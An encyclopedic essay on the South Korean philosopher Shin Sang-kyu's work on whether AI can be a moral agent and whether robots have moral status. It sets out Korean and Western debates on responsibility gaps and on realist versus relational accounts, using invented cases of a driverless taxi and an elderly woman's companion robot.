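# Shin Sang-kyu on the moral status of artificial agents and robots

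## Who is Shin Sang-kyu, and what does Shin ask about machines?

Shin Sang-kyu (신상규, also romanised as Sangkyu Shin) is a South Korean philosopher who writes on artificial intelligence and posthumanism, a field that studies what happens to the idea of the human once technology can remake people and build machines that resemble them. Two of Shin's papers deal directly with the ethics of AI. In 2017, Shin asked whether an AI system can be an autonomous moral agent, a being whose acts others can judge right or wrong as its own. In 2019, Shin asked what would give a robot moral status, so that people would owe it something for its own sake. Both papers appeared in Korean philosophy journals in the years after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul.

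### Career and writings

Shin taught at Ewha Womans University in Seoul in the second half of the 2010s. The evidence is a course list on the personal website of a colleague, the philosopher of science Hyundeuk Cheon. The page, *Teaching*, lists an online course on "Posthuman Studies" with "Prof. Sangkyu Shin" under Cheon's own years at Ewha, 2015 to 2018. The course was on K-MOOC, the Korean government's platform for free university courses, so it was meant for the general public as well as students.

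Ewha was interested in the subject before AI became a national topic. In May 2014, almost two years before the AlphaGo match, it hosted an international conference, "Mapping Trans- and Posthumanism as Fields of Discourses". In the keynote lecture, *Postmodernism*, the German philosopher Wolfgang Welsch (2014) explained, at the organisers' request, how posthumanism relates to postmodernism. Shin's own writing on posthumanity also goes back to 2014, so the later papers on machines grew out of older work and were not simply a response to the news.

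Shin's major work is a Korean book cited in English as *The Future of Homo Sapiens? The Posthuman and Transhumanism*. Shin continued the theme in a 2014 English paper on human nature and enhancement, published in *Metodo*. "Can Artificial Intelligence be an Autonomous Moral Agent?" (2017) appeared in *Cheolhak*, a Korean philosophy journal, and the later paper on robots, "The Moral Standings of Artificial Intelligence and A Relational Approach" (Shin 2019), in another Korean journal, *Cheolhak Yeongu*. In 2021 Shin returned to the older theme with an article on posthuman discourse and the posthuman narratives of science fiction.

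Most of this work is in Korean. This account of Shin's views is based on the abstracts of the 2014 and 2019 papers, and on little more than titles and other scholars' citations for the book, the 2017 paper and the 2021 article. It does not draw on the full text of any of these works.

### From the posthuman to the machine

"Posthuman" has at least two meanings in the Korean literature, which Lee Da-un (2018) explains in *포스트휴먼 시대의 텔레비전드라마*, a study of television drama in the posthuman age. One comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes a progression from human to transhuman to posthuman. In the transhuman stage, technology holds off ageing and improves people's mental and physical abilities. A posthuman is a redesigned being that radically exceeds the present human species. The other meaning comes from the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, for whom the posthuman is a condition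 in which no essential difference or absolute boundary separates bodily existence from computer simulation, or a biological organism from a cybernetic mechanism.

Bostrom uses "posthuman" to mean a possible descendant of ours, while Hayles uses it for a way of understanding what people and machines already are, which requires no new species. The title of Shin's book pairs "the posthuman" with "transhumanism", the movement that favours using technology to surpass human limits, so the book's subject includes at least Bostrom's meaning.

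Shin (2014) also uses that first meaning in *The ethical implications of human nature and posthumanity*. There, Shin challenges a familiar objection to enhancement, that altering human nature through technology would desecrate moral values, including human dignity. Shin asks what "human nature" means in such an objection and answers that it can play three different roles in ethics.

Human nature can mean the conditions of practical rationality and moral agency, the capacities someone needs to act for reasons and to answer for what they do. It can also mean a limit on what morality may feasibly demand, or a limit on what counts as good for human beings. The following examples are not Shin's. A drug that left people calmer but unable to weigh reasons would damage human nature in the first sense. A moral rule that required parents to feel nothing special for their own children would probably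 exceed the second limit, since hardly anyone could follow it. A treatment that removed the wish for company might conflict with human nature in the third sense, if friendship is part of a good life for humans.

Shin finds partially good reasons against enhancement in each of the three, but argues that none of them is a sufficient reason to object to enhancement in general. This conclusion rules out the general argument that a change is wrong simply because it changes human nature. It does not support enhancement as such, and one could still oppose a particular drug or procedure because of its effects.

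The first of Shin's three senses raises a question about machines, although the 2014 abstract concerns only humans. If human nature matters to ethics partly because it supplies the conditions for moral agency, could something that is not human also meet those conditions? This is close to the question in the title of the 2017 paper. The connection is an inference from the order and subjects of the papers, and Shin may have reached the later question another way.

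Doubting the line between humans and machines also raises the question of what people owe machines. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, describe moral standing as a matter of who or what deserves moral consideration, and they note that traditional theories have often decided this by criteria such as rationality, sentience (the capacity to feel) and membership of a species. As long as the line looks fixed, the species criterion immediately excludes robots. Someone who doubts the line, as Hayles does, needs a reason other than "it is a machine" to deny robots moral consideration, though the doubt does not show that anyone owes them anything.

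One could look for such a reason inside the robot by asking whether it really has consciousness or emotion. Shin calls this the realist view. In the 2019 paper, Shin instead recommends a relational view, on which moral status arises from the concrete interactions between people and the robot.

### Doing wrong and being wronged

Shin's two papers ask different questions, and the case of an infant shows why. Suppose an eight-month-old baby pulls a cup of hot tea off a table and scalds its sister. The harm is real, but no sensible person blames the baby, who did not understand what it did and could not have guided its actions by reasons. Suppose instead that an adult leaves the same baby alone in a cold room for a night. The adult has wronged the baby, not merely upset its parents or broken a law.

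The baby is therefore a moral patient, a being that others can wrong, but not a moral agent, a being whose acts others can judge right or wrong as its own. Most adults are both. A stone is neither, because it does no wrong when it falls on someone and nobody wrongs it by breaking it.

Everyday life offers no obvious example of the remaining combination, an agent that is not a patient, but a machine might conceivably be one. Such a machine would understand moral reasons, act on them and be able to explain itself when challenged, but it would feel nothing and have no interests that anyone could harm. Some philosophers would say that this is impossible, perhaps because understanding a moral reason requires being able to care about something. But that claim needs an argument, because it does not follow from the meanings of "agent" and "patient".

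The questions "can a robot do wrong?" and "can anyone wrong a robot?" need separate answers. People ask the first when a machine has caused harm and they want to know whether to blame the machine, its makers, its users or nobody. They ask the second when someone proposes to beat a robot or wipe its memory, and they wonder whether this is any worse than scrapping a toaster. A court could rule that no robot is ever to blame and still leave the second question open, much as the law excuses infants from blame but also protects them.

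The 2017 paper takes up agency. The 2019 paper takes up moral status in the sense of standing as a moral patient, with emotional robots as its main case. (The phrase "moral status" is slippery, since some writers use it for agency as well.)

Shin's papers follow the same order as the wider debate. In *ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論*, a Japanese survey of recent work on the moral status of robots, Inohara (2022) reports that philosophers first approached the subject through agency, asking whether and how people could hold robots themselves responsible. Some then asked about moral consideration for robots, or "robot rights". The relational approach was the turning point in that second discussion. According to Inohara, part of its appeal is that it avoids an unpromising search for facts about whether robots are, or could be, sentient or conscious. Shin thus joined a debate already under way outside Korea,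 and the 2019 abstract names the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh as a proponent of the view it recommends.

### Korea after AlphaGo

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in March 2016. Go has a long history and a professional league in Korea, and many people had thought the game relied too much on intuition for a computer to master it soon. Lee Da-un describes an "AlphaGo shock" that combined wonder at the technology with fear that something people had made could turn people into losers. Public interest in AI rose sharply, as did talk of a "fourth industrial revolution".

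Television gives a rough measure of how far that interest spread. Three Korean dramas with humanoid robots as main characters reached the major broadcast channels within a year of each other: *Borg Mom* and *I'm Not a Robot*, which both began in 2017, and *Are You Human?*, which ran in summer 2018. The writer of *Are You Human?* had planned a drama about an AI robot as early as 2008, but it never went into production. Ten years later, a producer judged that viewers could now imagine a nearly human robot and would find the premise plausible enough.

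The plot of *Are You Human?* centers on the question of Shin's 2019 paper. A robotics scientist, separated from her son, builds a robot in his likeness. When the son falls into a coma, the robot takes his place as heir to a business empire. The people who know its secret treat it as a tool at first, but one of them becomes its friend and another, Kang So-bong, falls in love with it. Lee Da-un takes the message to be that people could not dismiss such a being as a mere machine and would have to grant it a standing similar or equal to a human's.

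In the same study, Lee Da-un cites a principle from Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under this principle, two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. A machine could therefore have the same moral status as a human, but someone must first establish that it has the experience. The characters in the drama change their minds without establishing this, by living alongside the robot and seeing how it treats them. Both the realist and relational views, which Shin contrasted a year later, are recognisable here. The drama is weak evidence for either view, since its writers can make the robot as lovable as they please. Lee Da-un makes the related criticism that the series rests on the rather naive assumption that an AI will stay good unless humans misuse it.

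Meanwhile, Korean academics were working on more immediate problems. In *Many Ways of Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, Kim Joon-sung (2017) examined agency and responsibility using self-driving cars and the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must choose who will die in an unavoidable accident. In law, Han (2018) observed in *A Basic Study on the Possibility of Artificial Intelligence as a Legal Entity* that most legal papers on AI dealt with autonomous vehicles and intellectual property. Han wanted lawyers to address the more basic topic of artificial moral agents, machines able to make moral judgments on their own, because Han thought it ultimately led to the question of whether an AI could be a legal person.

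Korean papers disagree on whether such machines would be real moral agents. Choi and Cheon (2017), in *The Moral Philosophical·Psychological Reflection on Artificial Moral Agent*, argue that they could count as real ones in certain circumstances. *On the Ethical Limitation of AMA (Artificial Moral Agent)* argues that AI cannot be an autonomous moral agent, so even an ideally designed machine of this kind could not prevent the dangers that AI may bring.

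The word "autonomous" is part of the difficulty. Engineers apply it to any system that works without step-by-step human control, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. For Immanuel Kant, autonomy meant governing oneself by a law one gives oneself, which is a much stricter standard. *Can Artificial Intelligence Be an Autonomous Entity?* concludes that AI cannot be autonomous in Kant's sense. It also objects on practical grounds that giving robotic systems autonomy would be wrong because of the risk it allows. The two points are somewhat in tension, since the second matters only if machines could have autonomy of some kind.

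The question of what people owe to machines received less attention in this literature, though Shin was not alone in raising it. A year before Shin's paper, Kim Gwang-yeon's *인공지능 및 사이버휴먼 시대의 윤리적 논쟁과 규범윤리의 요청* (Kim, 2018), on AI and cyborgs, listed both "moral status" and "relationship-oriented ethics" among its keywords.

The Kantian side of the argument still has defenders. *Can Artificial Intelligence Be a Member of the Moral Community?* argues that even a future AI that reaches or surpasses human-level intelligence could not be a member. It appeared in May 2025 in *Cheolhak*, the journal that published Shin's 2017 paper. One of its reasons is that moral norms apply only to a being with the rational capacity to follow or break them, and that AI has no such capacity.

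## Can an AI system be a moral agent, and who answers for what it does?

The title and catalogue entries of Shin's 2017 paper do not show whether Shin thought AI could be an autonomous moral agent, so none of the conclusions below is Shin's. Other philosophers, several writing in Korean journals at about the same time, disagree widely on this question, often because they mean different things by "autonomous" and "agent".

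Suppose a company runs driverless taxis that learn from experience. The cars have learned to brake gently for drifting rubbish, because hard braking led to rear-end collisions. One night a man crosses the road pushing a bicycle hung with plastic bags. The software classifies him as rubbish, so the taxi brakes too late and hits him, breaking his leg. No engineer wrote the rule it followed, the passenger never touched the controls, and the company's tests had not revealed the problem. The man may want someone to blame, and he may also want an explanation from whoever is answerable for the decision. He will certainly want repair, meaning money for his injury and a change to the cars.

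### Agency without a mind

Philosophers have traditionally asked whether artificial agents have mental states, feelings or emotions. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set that question aside and defend what they call "mind-less morality". They argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility.

Their method starts from a "level of abstraction", which is a choice about which features of a system to observe. A passenger observes the taxi's speed, route and stops. An engineer observes sensor readings and the numbers inside the software. Whether something is an agent depends on the level, and at the chosen level it must meet three conditions:

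- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state. The taxi slows when a light turns red.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus. A ticking clock can do this too, so the requirement is far weaker than anything in Kant.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes state. The taxis did so when they learned to brake gently for rubbish. An ordinary thermostat fails here because its rule stays the same.

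Morality is then defined by a threshold on something an observer can measure. Let *f(a)* be the speed at which the taxi passes within a metre of a person during action *a*, and let *t* be the highest acceptable speed. The taxi is morally good if *f(a)* ≤ *t* for all its actions, and morally evil if *f(a)* > *t* for even one. By this definition the collision makes the taxi evil, even after thousands of safe trips. The definition would also make most human drivers evil, so the word has lost much of its usual meaning.

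That loss matters less than it may seem, because Floridi and Sanders separate an agent's morality from its responsibility. They can call the taxi a source of evil, and hold it accountable in that thin sense, without blaming it or expecting it to justify itself. Engineers respond by correcting the taxi, taking it off the road or deleting its software. The same approach lets Floridi and Sanders treat animals and organisations as moral agents. They describe the main "cost" of their view as the enlargement of the class of moral agents to include artificial ones.

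Korean philosophers were discussing Floridi's ideas in the year Shin's paper appeared, though no available evidence shows that Shin used them. In *A Theory of Information Ethics in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Mok Kwangsu (2017) argued that Floridi's wider information ethics blurs facts and values, which leaves it open to relativism. Mok wanted Floridi to explain what makes a level of abstraction morally appropriate. The taxi example has the same weakness. The car's speed can be measured, but someone has to judge that the limit should be 10 kilometres an hour and not 30, and under a high enough limit the taxi that broke a man's leg would count as a good agent.

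The choice of level also affects who answers for the harm. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* contrasts the user's view of a system with the designer's, using an imagined system controlled by a table. If nothing can modify the table, the designer can see that the system only carries out what the table contains. The paper concludes that such a system is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible, even if users see what looks like independent behaviour.

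The taxis are a harder case because their table changed after they left the factory. But the company chose to let it change, decided what the cars could learn from, and kept selling rides while they learned. The company owes an explanation for these choices, though they do not make it guilty of everything the cars later do.

*An Experimental Discussion on the Possibility of Artificial Moral Agent in Neo-Confucianism* (2023) gives mindless morality a narrower role. It draws on Yulgok, a sixteenth-century Korean thinker who described the workings of the mind as an "automatic pattern" of *gi*, the material force that makes up things. The study rejects morality without consciousness as a form of self-cultivation but treats it as possible in governing others. This division suits the taxi quite well, because a traffic authority needs the car to drive safely and nobody needs it to cultivate itself.

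### Autonomy as self-rule

*Can Artificial Intelligence Be an Autonomous Entity?*, published in the issue of *Cheolhak* after Shin's, treats engineers' use of "autonomous" as a likely source of confusion. It argues that autonomy is a precondition for responsibility and rights, so whether an AI is autonomous affects how people should divide blame and credit for what it does. Someone who moves from "autonomous vehicle" to "autonomous agent" without noticing that the meaning has changed may shift some of the blame from the company to the car.

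The paper considers both whether AI can be autonomous and whether it would be right to make it so. To answer these questions, it examines autonomy in Rousseau, Kant and the contemporary American philosopher John Christman. Rousseau described freedom as obedience to a law one prescribes to oneself, and Kant made a similar idea the basis of morality. Christman is concerned with personal autonomy, which roughly means that a person's motives are really their own.

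The taxi is not a counterexample to the paper's claim that AI cannot be autonomous in Kant's sense, even though its braking rule came from its own learning and no human wrote it. For Kant, giving oneself a law involves recognising a principle as binding on any rational being and acting on it for that reason. The taxi's training adjusted numbers to reduce a loss function that engineers had chosen, and the taxi never considered whether gentle braking was a rule that everyone should follow.

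The paper's warning about the risk of autonomous AI relies instead on the property that Christman treats as central to an autonomous being. A taxi with its own aims, for example, might pursue some that its passengers do not share. Using two standards removes much of the apparent tension in the paper, which calls Kant's kind of autonomy impossible but warns against a kind that people might manage to build.

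How far the warning applies depends on how much a system directs itself. Letting a car learn when to brake already gives up some control, and banning that outright could prevent useful safety improvements. The warning also doesn't settle the status of a machine that someone builds despite it. If the machine really had the property Christman describes, its makers would have acted wrongly, but it might still be an agent.

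Other Korean papers reach the same negative answer for different reasons. *On the Ethical Limitation of AMA (Artificial Moral Agent)* connects the limits of such machines with Hannah Arendt's idea of thinking. Arendt, who reported on the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, believed that people can do terrible things by failing to think about what they are doing. On that view, giving a machine good rules is not enough, because people can also apply rules without thinking.

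*Some Reflection on Artificial Intelligence and Moral Responsibility* (2022) instead appeals to determinism. On this view, humans build AI systems, so what the systems do is determined. They cannot act otherwise and therefore bear no moral responsibility. But if physical causes also determine human choices, the same reasoning would excuse human drivers along with the taxi. Many philosophers reply that responsibility requires the ability to respond to reasons, and that this ability is compatible with determinism. Parents and schools also shape people, so the argument is incomplete without an explanation of why programming removes responsibility when upbringing does not.

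Two papers weaken the contrast between humans and machines without showing that any machine is an agent. In *Artifacts and Conditions for Attribution of Responsibility*, Kim Namho (2018) starts from the common idea that a moral agent is a rational being who can tell right from wrong. Kim argues, against the philosopher Donald Davidson, that a rational being does not need a network of propositional beliefs, such as the belief that the road is clear. If Kim is right, machines can't be excluded just because they have no real beliefs, though they would still have to be able to tell right from wrong.

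*Reevaluating Human Autonomy and Moral Agent* (2025) accepts that autonomy may be a condition for responsibility but points out that it does not guarantee good conduct. It also questions whether humans are fully autonomous, and proposes an ethics of duties that come from society. This is a useful caution against comparing a real taxi with an ideal human driver, since a tired driver acting from habit may also fall well short of Kant's standard. But someone can later ask the driver, unlike the taxi, to consider what happened and accept that it was wrong.

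### Norms, sanctions and the triage test

Lee Byeongdeok's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be a Member of the Moral Community?* gives three arguments against admitting a sufficiently intelligent machine to the moral community. It starts from Kant's view that all rational beings belong to that community, which might seem to include such a machine. The three arguments differ in how much they bear on agency.

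According to the argument that AI lacks the rational capacity to follow or break moral norms, the taxi did not violate a duty of care towards the man with the bicycle, any more than a falling roof tile would have. Floridi and Sanders could accept this and still call the taxi a moral agent, because their threshold applies only to conduct. The disagreement is partly about what "moral agent" should mean.

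It is hard to explain how something could match human intelligence and still lack the capacity. One of the paper's keywords is "genuine choice", which suggests that Lee sees a difference between choosing and merely producing an output. But suppose a future taxi could state a norm, detect that its planned route would break it, and change the route for that reason. Outwardly, it would behave like a conscientious driver. Anyone who denied that it had made a genuine choice would need a further condition, such as consciousness or the ability to care about the outcome. Some philosophers hold that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons.

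Lee argues that to regard AI as governed by moral norms, people must be able to enforce those norms through effective social sanctions. A sanction works by restricting or harming someone's self-interest, and Lee argues that AI has no genuine self-interest. On this view, if a city withdrew a driverless taxi's permit, it would cost the company money without harming the taxi.

This is convincing as a point about punishment but weaker as an argument against agency, because a dying man whom no penalty could frighten can still commit murder. Some sanctions also don't depend on self-interest. Taking a dangerous driver off the road protects other people whether or not the driver minds, and the same is true of a taxi. Retraining also changes what the taxi will do next, although Lee could reasonably compare that to adjusting a brake. Sanctions cannot deter the taxi through fear or make it sorry, so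 anyone who wants either result has to look for a human being or a company.

The last argument uses the "Turing Triage Test", which the philosopher Robert Sparrow proposed to judge whether a machine has the same moral status as a human. In Sparrow's scenario, a hospital administrator in a power failure can save either a patient or an AI system, but not both. The machine passes if this is the same kind of moral dilemma as choosing between two human lives. Lee thinks there are strong reasons to deny that AI would pass.

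Even if Lee is right, the argument has little to do with the question in Shin's 2017 title. The test concerns moral patients, and an infant would pass it without being a moral agent, while a machine that failed it might still be capable of doing wrong. The argument fits Lee's question better, because membership in a moral community can include both what members owe and what others owe them.

### Solving the easy problems first

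These disputes could last a long time, and the man with the broken leg needs an answer sooner. Lee Sangwook (2019), in *Possibility of AI as Moral Agent, Easy and Difficult Problem*, proposes dividing the issues into easy and hard problems, using autonomous vehicles as the example. Society would solve the easy problems by extending ethical ideas and legal frameworks it already accepts. As those solutions accumulate, solutions to the hard problems would gradually take shape.

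Lee Sangwook uses the history of the legal person as a model. The law came to treat companies as able to own property, make contracts and appear in court without first having to establish that they had minds. In the taxi case, the easy problems would plausibly include who must insure the car, who must hand over its driving records and who pays for the injury. A hard problem would be whether the taxi itself could deserve blame.

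Lee Sangwook considers the objection that the plan is impossible because the two kinds of problem are essentially linked. For example, it might seem that a court cannot decide who should pay until it knows whether the taxi is an agent. Lee replies that solutions develop through a social process that builds on itself, whereas the objection assumes that people reach them all at once and from first principles.

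The reply is persuasive about compensation, because courts can order a company to pay for an injury without a theory of group minds. It is less clear that progress on the easy problems leads to answers to the hard ones. Company law is old and detailed, yet philosophers still disagree about whether a company can be guilty in the way a person can. Good rules on insurance and evidence might usefully reduce the need to ask whether the taxi was to blame, without answering that question.

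### When nobody seems to be to blame

The taxi case looks like a "responsibility gap". *A Critical Reflection on the Issue of 'the Responsibility of Artificial Intelligence'* (2023) describes this as a situation where nobody directly controls the particular action of an autonomous robot, so it seems wrong to hold a human responsible, but it does not seem appropriate to hold the robot responsible either. Some philosophers deny that this is a real problem, while others accept the gap and look for ways to deal with it. The paper concentrates on those who accept it, because many of them seem to do so too easily.

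The suspicion is reasonable here. People at the company controlled the conditions that made it possible for the car to brake gently for this man, though nobody there controlled the decision itself. They let the cars revise a safety rule on public roads, and they could have tested the revised rule on people carrying unusual loads. A court could find them negligent without proof that anyone foresaw this exact accident. If their tests fell below a reasonable standard, they are to blame and there is no responsibility gap. If the tests were as good as anyone could expect, perhaps nobody is to blame, as when a healthy-looking tree falls on a passer-by. The company would still have to explain what went wrong and change the cars.

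One proposal would place the fault earlier, in the decision to put the taxi on the road. *Condition for Employing Intelligent Artifacts as Human Surrogate* (2019) asks when it is rational to let a machine stand in for a person. Its main example is a "level 5" car, which can drive itself wherever and whenever a human could. The paper argues that using such a car would be unreasonable unless the car perceives its surroundings through the same system of categories as the human it replaces. It describes this as extremely difficult, though not impossible in principle.

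The taxi fails this condition badly, since few human drivers would mistake a man with a bicycle for rubbish. Shared categories would also help with answerability, because the man could understand and challenge an explanation like "the car classified you as a cyclist and misjudged your speed". However, the condition is very strict as a requirement for using the car at all. If a fleet made strange mistakes of this kind but injured half as many people as human drivers do, keeping it off the road would spare some people a bizarre accident, but more people would be injured in ordinary ones.

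Where nobody has done anything clearly wrong, some philosophers try to separate responsibility from fault. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, considers harm that arises from the combined actions of many parties. Strict liability in law is similar, in that a company may have to pay for damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. In the taxi case, strict liability would compensate the man without a search for a culprit. It would also give the company a reason to look for the next dangerous rule before someone is injured.

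Researchers at Pusan National University go further and propose sharing duties between humans and AI systems, according to EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility*. They observe that developers and users typically neither intend nor foresee the harm, and they develop notions of responsibility to cover such cases. The taxi might have a duty to record its errors and stop when it detects one, although engineers would have to build in both functions. But if a court assigned the taxi part of the duty to pay for the injury and reduced the company's part accordingly, the man would receive less money, because the taxi owns nothing.

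## Why does Shin base a robot's moral status on relations?

In the 2019 paper on robots, Shin starts from the feelings people develop for machines. Shin asks whether humans and machines could have an emotional relationship at all, and then looks for a way to make sense of that experience. In *A Preliminary Study on the Moral Status of AI Robots*, another Korean philosopher, Kim Sang-deuk (2021), instead treats whether robots can be moral agents as the key to their status.

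The following example is invented and does not come from Shin. Mrs Yoon, a widow of 82, has lived for six years with a companion robot shaped like a bear cub. It turns its head when she speaks, remembers her husband's name and droops its ears when she puts on her coat. She says good night to it. Its battery is failing, and the manufacturer no longer makes the part. Her son wants to buy the new model and throw the old bear away. He can see that this might upset his mother, but would it also wrong the bear?

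### From emotional interaction to moral status

Shin begins by arguing that anyone who recognises emotional interaction between a human and a machine thereby acknowledges some kind of "alterity relation" with the machine, a relation in which a person meets something as an other and not as a mere tool. Shin then argues that acknowledging this relation means giving the machine a certain moral status.

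Whether the first step follows depends on what counts as emotional interaction. On the most promising reading, it means that each side responds to the other. Mrs Yoon's moods respond to what the bear does, and the bear's behaviour changes in response to hers, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. The bear takes turns with her, so it is fair to say that she meets it as some kind of other. Feelings on her side alone wouldn't be enough, because a violinist may grieve for a stolen violin without ever having met it as an other. Requiring feelings on both sides would make the step easy, but it would assume that the robot has emotions, which is what people disagree about.

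The second step depends on what "other" means. The American philosopher Don Ihde used "alterity relation" for cases where people deal with a technology as a "quasi-other", such as a video game that a player competes against. Nobody thinks the player owes the game anything. For the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, by contrast, meeting the other is an ethical event, because the other's "face" appeals to my responsibility. If the bear were an other in this sense, Mrs Yoon would have to grant it moral status, because meeting an other includes feeling its claim on her.

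So the argument could shift between two meanings of "other". Six years of turn-taking are enough to make the bear an other in Ihde's sense, but the second step requires something closer to Levinas's. To connect them, Shin would have to show that emotional interaction, unlike competing against a game, makes people feel that the machine has a claim on them. That is plausible for Mrs Yoon, who would feel guilty about leaving the bear in a cupboard, but less so for someone who chats to a robot receptionist for five minutes.

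Even with this gap, the argument raises a problem for people who describe a robot as both a friend and an ordinary appliance. A company that advertises the bear as a true friend for the elderly, for example, can't easily add that it is an appliance like any other. The company could avoid the conflict by denying that any emotional interaction ever took place, but then it would have to say its customers are under an illusion.

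The two steps show at most that people *give* a machine moral status. To address whether people are right to do so, Shin compares two views of where moral status comes from.

### The realist view

The realist view, which Shin treats as the standard position, looks for the answer in the robot's own emotion and consciousness. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, sets out this kind of reasoning as a syllogism, which in brief runs:

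1. *x* has property *p*.
2. Whatever has *p* has moral status *s*.
3. So *x* has *s*.

The argument is valid, but it can only establish that a robot has moral status, not that it lacks it. The second line makes *p* sufficient for moral status, so a robot without *p* might still qualify in another way. The realist view, as Shin describes it, is stronger because it makes a robot's moral status depend on whether it has the relevant properties, so a robot that lacks them has no such status.

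On this view there is a correct answer about the bear's moral status, and Shin's Korean abstract adds that the properties settle it objectively. If the bear feels nothing, Mrs Yoon owes it nothing for its own sake, however much she loves it. If it does feel, it had moral status even in its box at the warehouse, before anyone met it. Everyone in Korea could be wrong to grant it moral status, or wrong to deny it. Much of the view's appeal is that it explains how a whole society can be mistaken about whom it is wronging, as slaveholding societies were.

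A realist would therefore want to know how the bear works. Suppose its ears droop because a sensor detects a coat and triggers one of forty stored movements, and nothing else in the machine resembles an emotion. The realist would then conclude that throwing the bear away does not wrong it. Mrs Yoon's six years with the bear would not change that conclusion, because they are evidence only about her. Her son should still be careful, since she may grieve, but he owes that duty to her.

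Realists disagree about which property matters. In animal ethics, as Coeckelbergh notes, Tom Regan chose being the "subject of a life" and Peter Singer chose the capacity to suffer. For AI, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh cite Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle* (2025), which relies on sentience, or even a high probability of it. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026) defends the properties-based approach with a different list: rationality, intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness. The choice of property could decide whether the bear has moral status. If the bear ran on a good language model, it might plan Mrs Yoon's medical appointments better than her son could. That would count towards intelligence but would not show that the bear could suffer.

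### Doubts about both premises

Shin argues that the realist view has limits and problems when applied to AI robots, but the abstract does not list them. The objections below are Coeckelbergh's. Shin recommends Coeckelbergh's approach and may well share some of them, but that is only an inference.

Coeckelbergh doubts both premises of the syllogism, and therefore its conclusion. The first premise is that *x* has *p*, but nobody can directly observe consciousness or the capacity to suffer in another being. The second is that having *p* gives a being moral status, but there is no "Book of Values" in which to look that up.

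If the doubt about the first premise rests on a demand for certainty, it applies to humans too. Mrs Yoon can't directly observe her son's consciousness either, but nobody doubts his moral status for that reason. Coeckelbergh accepts a criticism close to this one, which the philosopher Steve Torrance had made of an earlier book. The demand for certainty comes from Descartes, and Coeckelbergh sees no reason to keep it. But without that demand, a realist can rely on probability, as Sebo does.

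Even so, it is harder to tell whether a robot feels pain than whether a dog does. People infer a dog's pain partly from its behaviour and partly from a nervous system and evolutionary history that resemble their own. The bear has no such nervous system or history, and its behaviour is hard to trust as evidence because its designers chose the drooping ears to look sad. A robot that uses a language model may talk movingly about loneliness because it learned from human writing, whether or not it feels lonely. The correct answer may therefore be very hard for a realist to find, but this difficulty does not show that there isn't one.

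The doubt about the second premise applies to the relational view as well. If no Book of Values confirms that suffering matters, none confirms that relationships matter either. Coeckelbergh warns that a theory which merely replaced properties with relations would become another dogma. He proposes studying the relation between the person who ascribes moral status and the being that receives it, and asking what makes the ascription possible. This avoids that dogma, but it somewhat changes the subject, from the realist's question of whether the bear has moral status to the question of how anyone comes to think that it does.

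Coeckelbergh had already raised two other difficulties in 2010. The first was that the usual criteria were too demanding to be useful. Robots at the time were neither conscious nor sentient, so theories based on those properties offered no guidance on the social robots that people were starting to live with. A realist can reply that these theories do offer guidance, because they imply that nobody owes these robots anything. The second difficulty, already familiar from animal ethics, was that some humans lack the property in question. This is a serious problem for criteria such as rationality or self-awareness, which newborn babies do not meet, but it matters much less for sentience, because babies can feel pain.

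### When people know it is a machine

In a 2013 paper, Coeckelbergh makes another objection, which is closer to Shin's starting point. Elderly people stroke and talk to Paro, a care robot that looks like a baby seal. People who play with the robot dinosaur Pleo take care that it does not fall. Most of these people know that the robot is a machine. Coeckelbergh calls this a gap between reasoning and experience, and argues that on the standard view it can only be a mistake. Defenders of that view have to ask such people, "Don't you know this is a machine?", even though they do.

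Knowing a robot's properties for certain would not determine how people treat it. If an engineer proved to Mrs Yoon that the robot bear felt nothing, she might accept the proof and still say good night to it.

This is good evidence that beliefs about consciousness do not guide how people treat robots, but it is weaker evidence about robots' moral status. A realist can explain the behaviour through anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human qualities into other things, and compare it to flinching at a horror film. People who flinch are neither ignorant nor childish, but their reaction is not evidence that the monster is real.

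Coeckelbergh would answer that anyone who makes this comparison has already assumed that the engineers' way of seeing the robot is correct. Engineers study robots as machines to take apart, but Mrs Yoon lives with hers and knows things about it that no specification contains, such as how it fits into her day. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words, but Coeckelbergh sees no reason to discount it in advance. That seems right about the relationship, which Mrs Yoon knows best. However, living with the bear may not tell her what it feels, if anything, and the engineer may know more about that.

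Shin aims to make sense of emotional experiences with machines, which suggests that this gap was also a concern in the 2019 paper. A theory that treats Mrs Yoon's six years as a long mistake does little to make sense of them.

### How status grows

On the relational view, people construct a being's moral status through everyday experience, before science or philosophy classifies the being. In the Korean abstract, people's dealings with the being are the "soil" in which its status grows. Coeckelbergh also uses this image in the 2013 paper.

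A child growing up with a cat illustrates what "before" means here. At two, the child learns to stroke the cat gently, not to pull its tail, and that it has a name. Years later, the child learns that cats are mammals and that mammals feel pain. By then the cat has long mattered in the household, and the biology serves to explain why.

Mrs Yoon meets the bear with habits she already had, such as how to greet a pet, how to talk to a baby and what to do with a broken radio. Shin places experiences like hers within "forms of life", Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for the shared practices that give people's words and actions their meaning. For Coeckelbergh, a form of life includes people's language, religion, technology and way of living together, and it makes some relations with robots possible and prevents others. Mrs Yoon's relation with the bear can grow if the staff at her day centre ask after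 it, but it may not if they laugh at her. Coeckelbergh thinks modern Western culture makes such relations difficult because it draws a sharp line between humans and things.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh go further and reverse the order of the realist argument. They argue that people first decide, in their dealings with a being, that it matters, and then "find" in it the properties that justify the decision. This surely happens, but it doesn't explain every case. In 2022 the United Kingdom extended its animal sentience law to crabs, lobsters and octopuses after a review of the scientific evidence, though few people in Britain had first formed close relationships with these animals. Shin's abstract makes only the more modest claim that everyday experience comes before scientific and philosophical categories, which this example doesn't refute.

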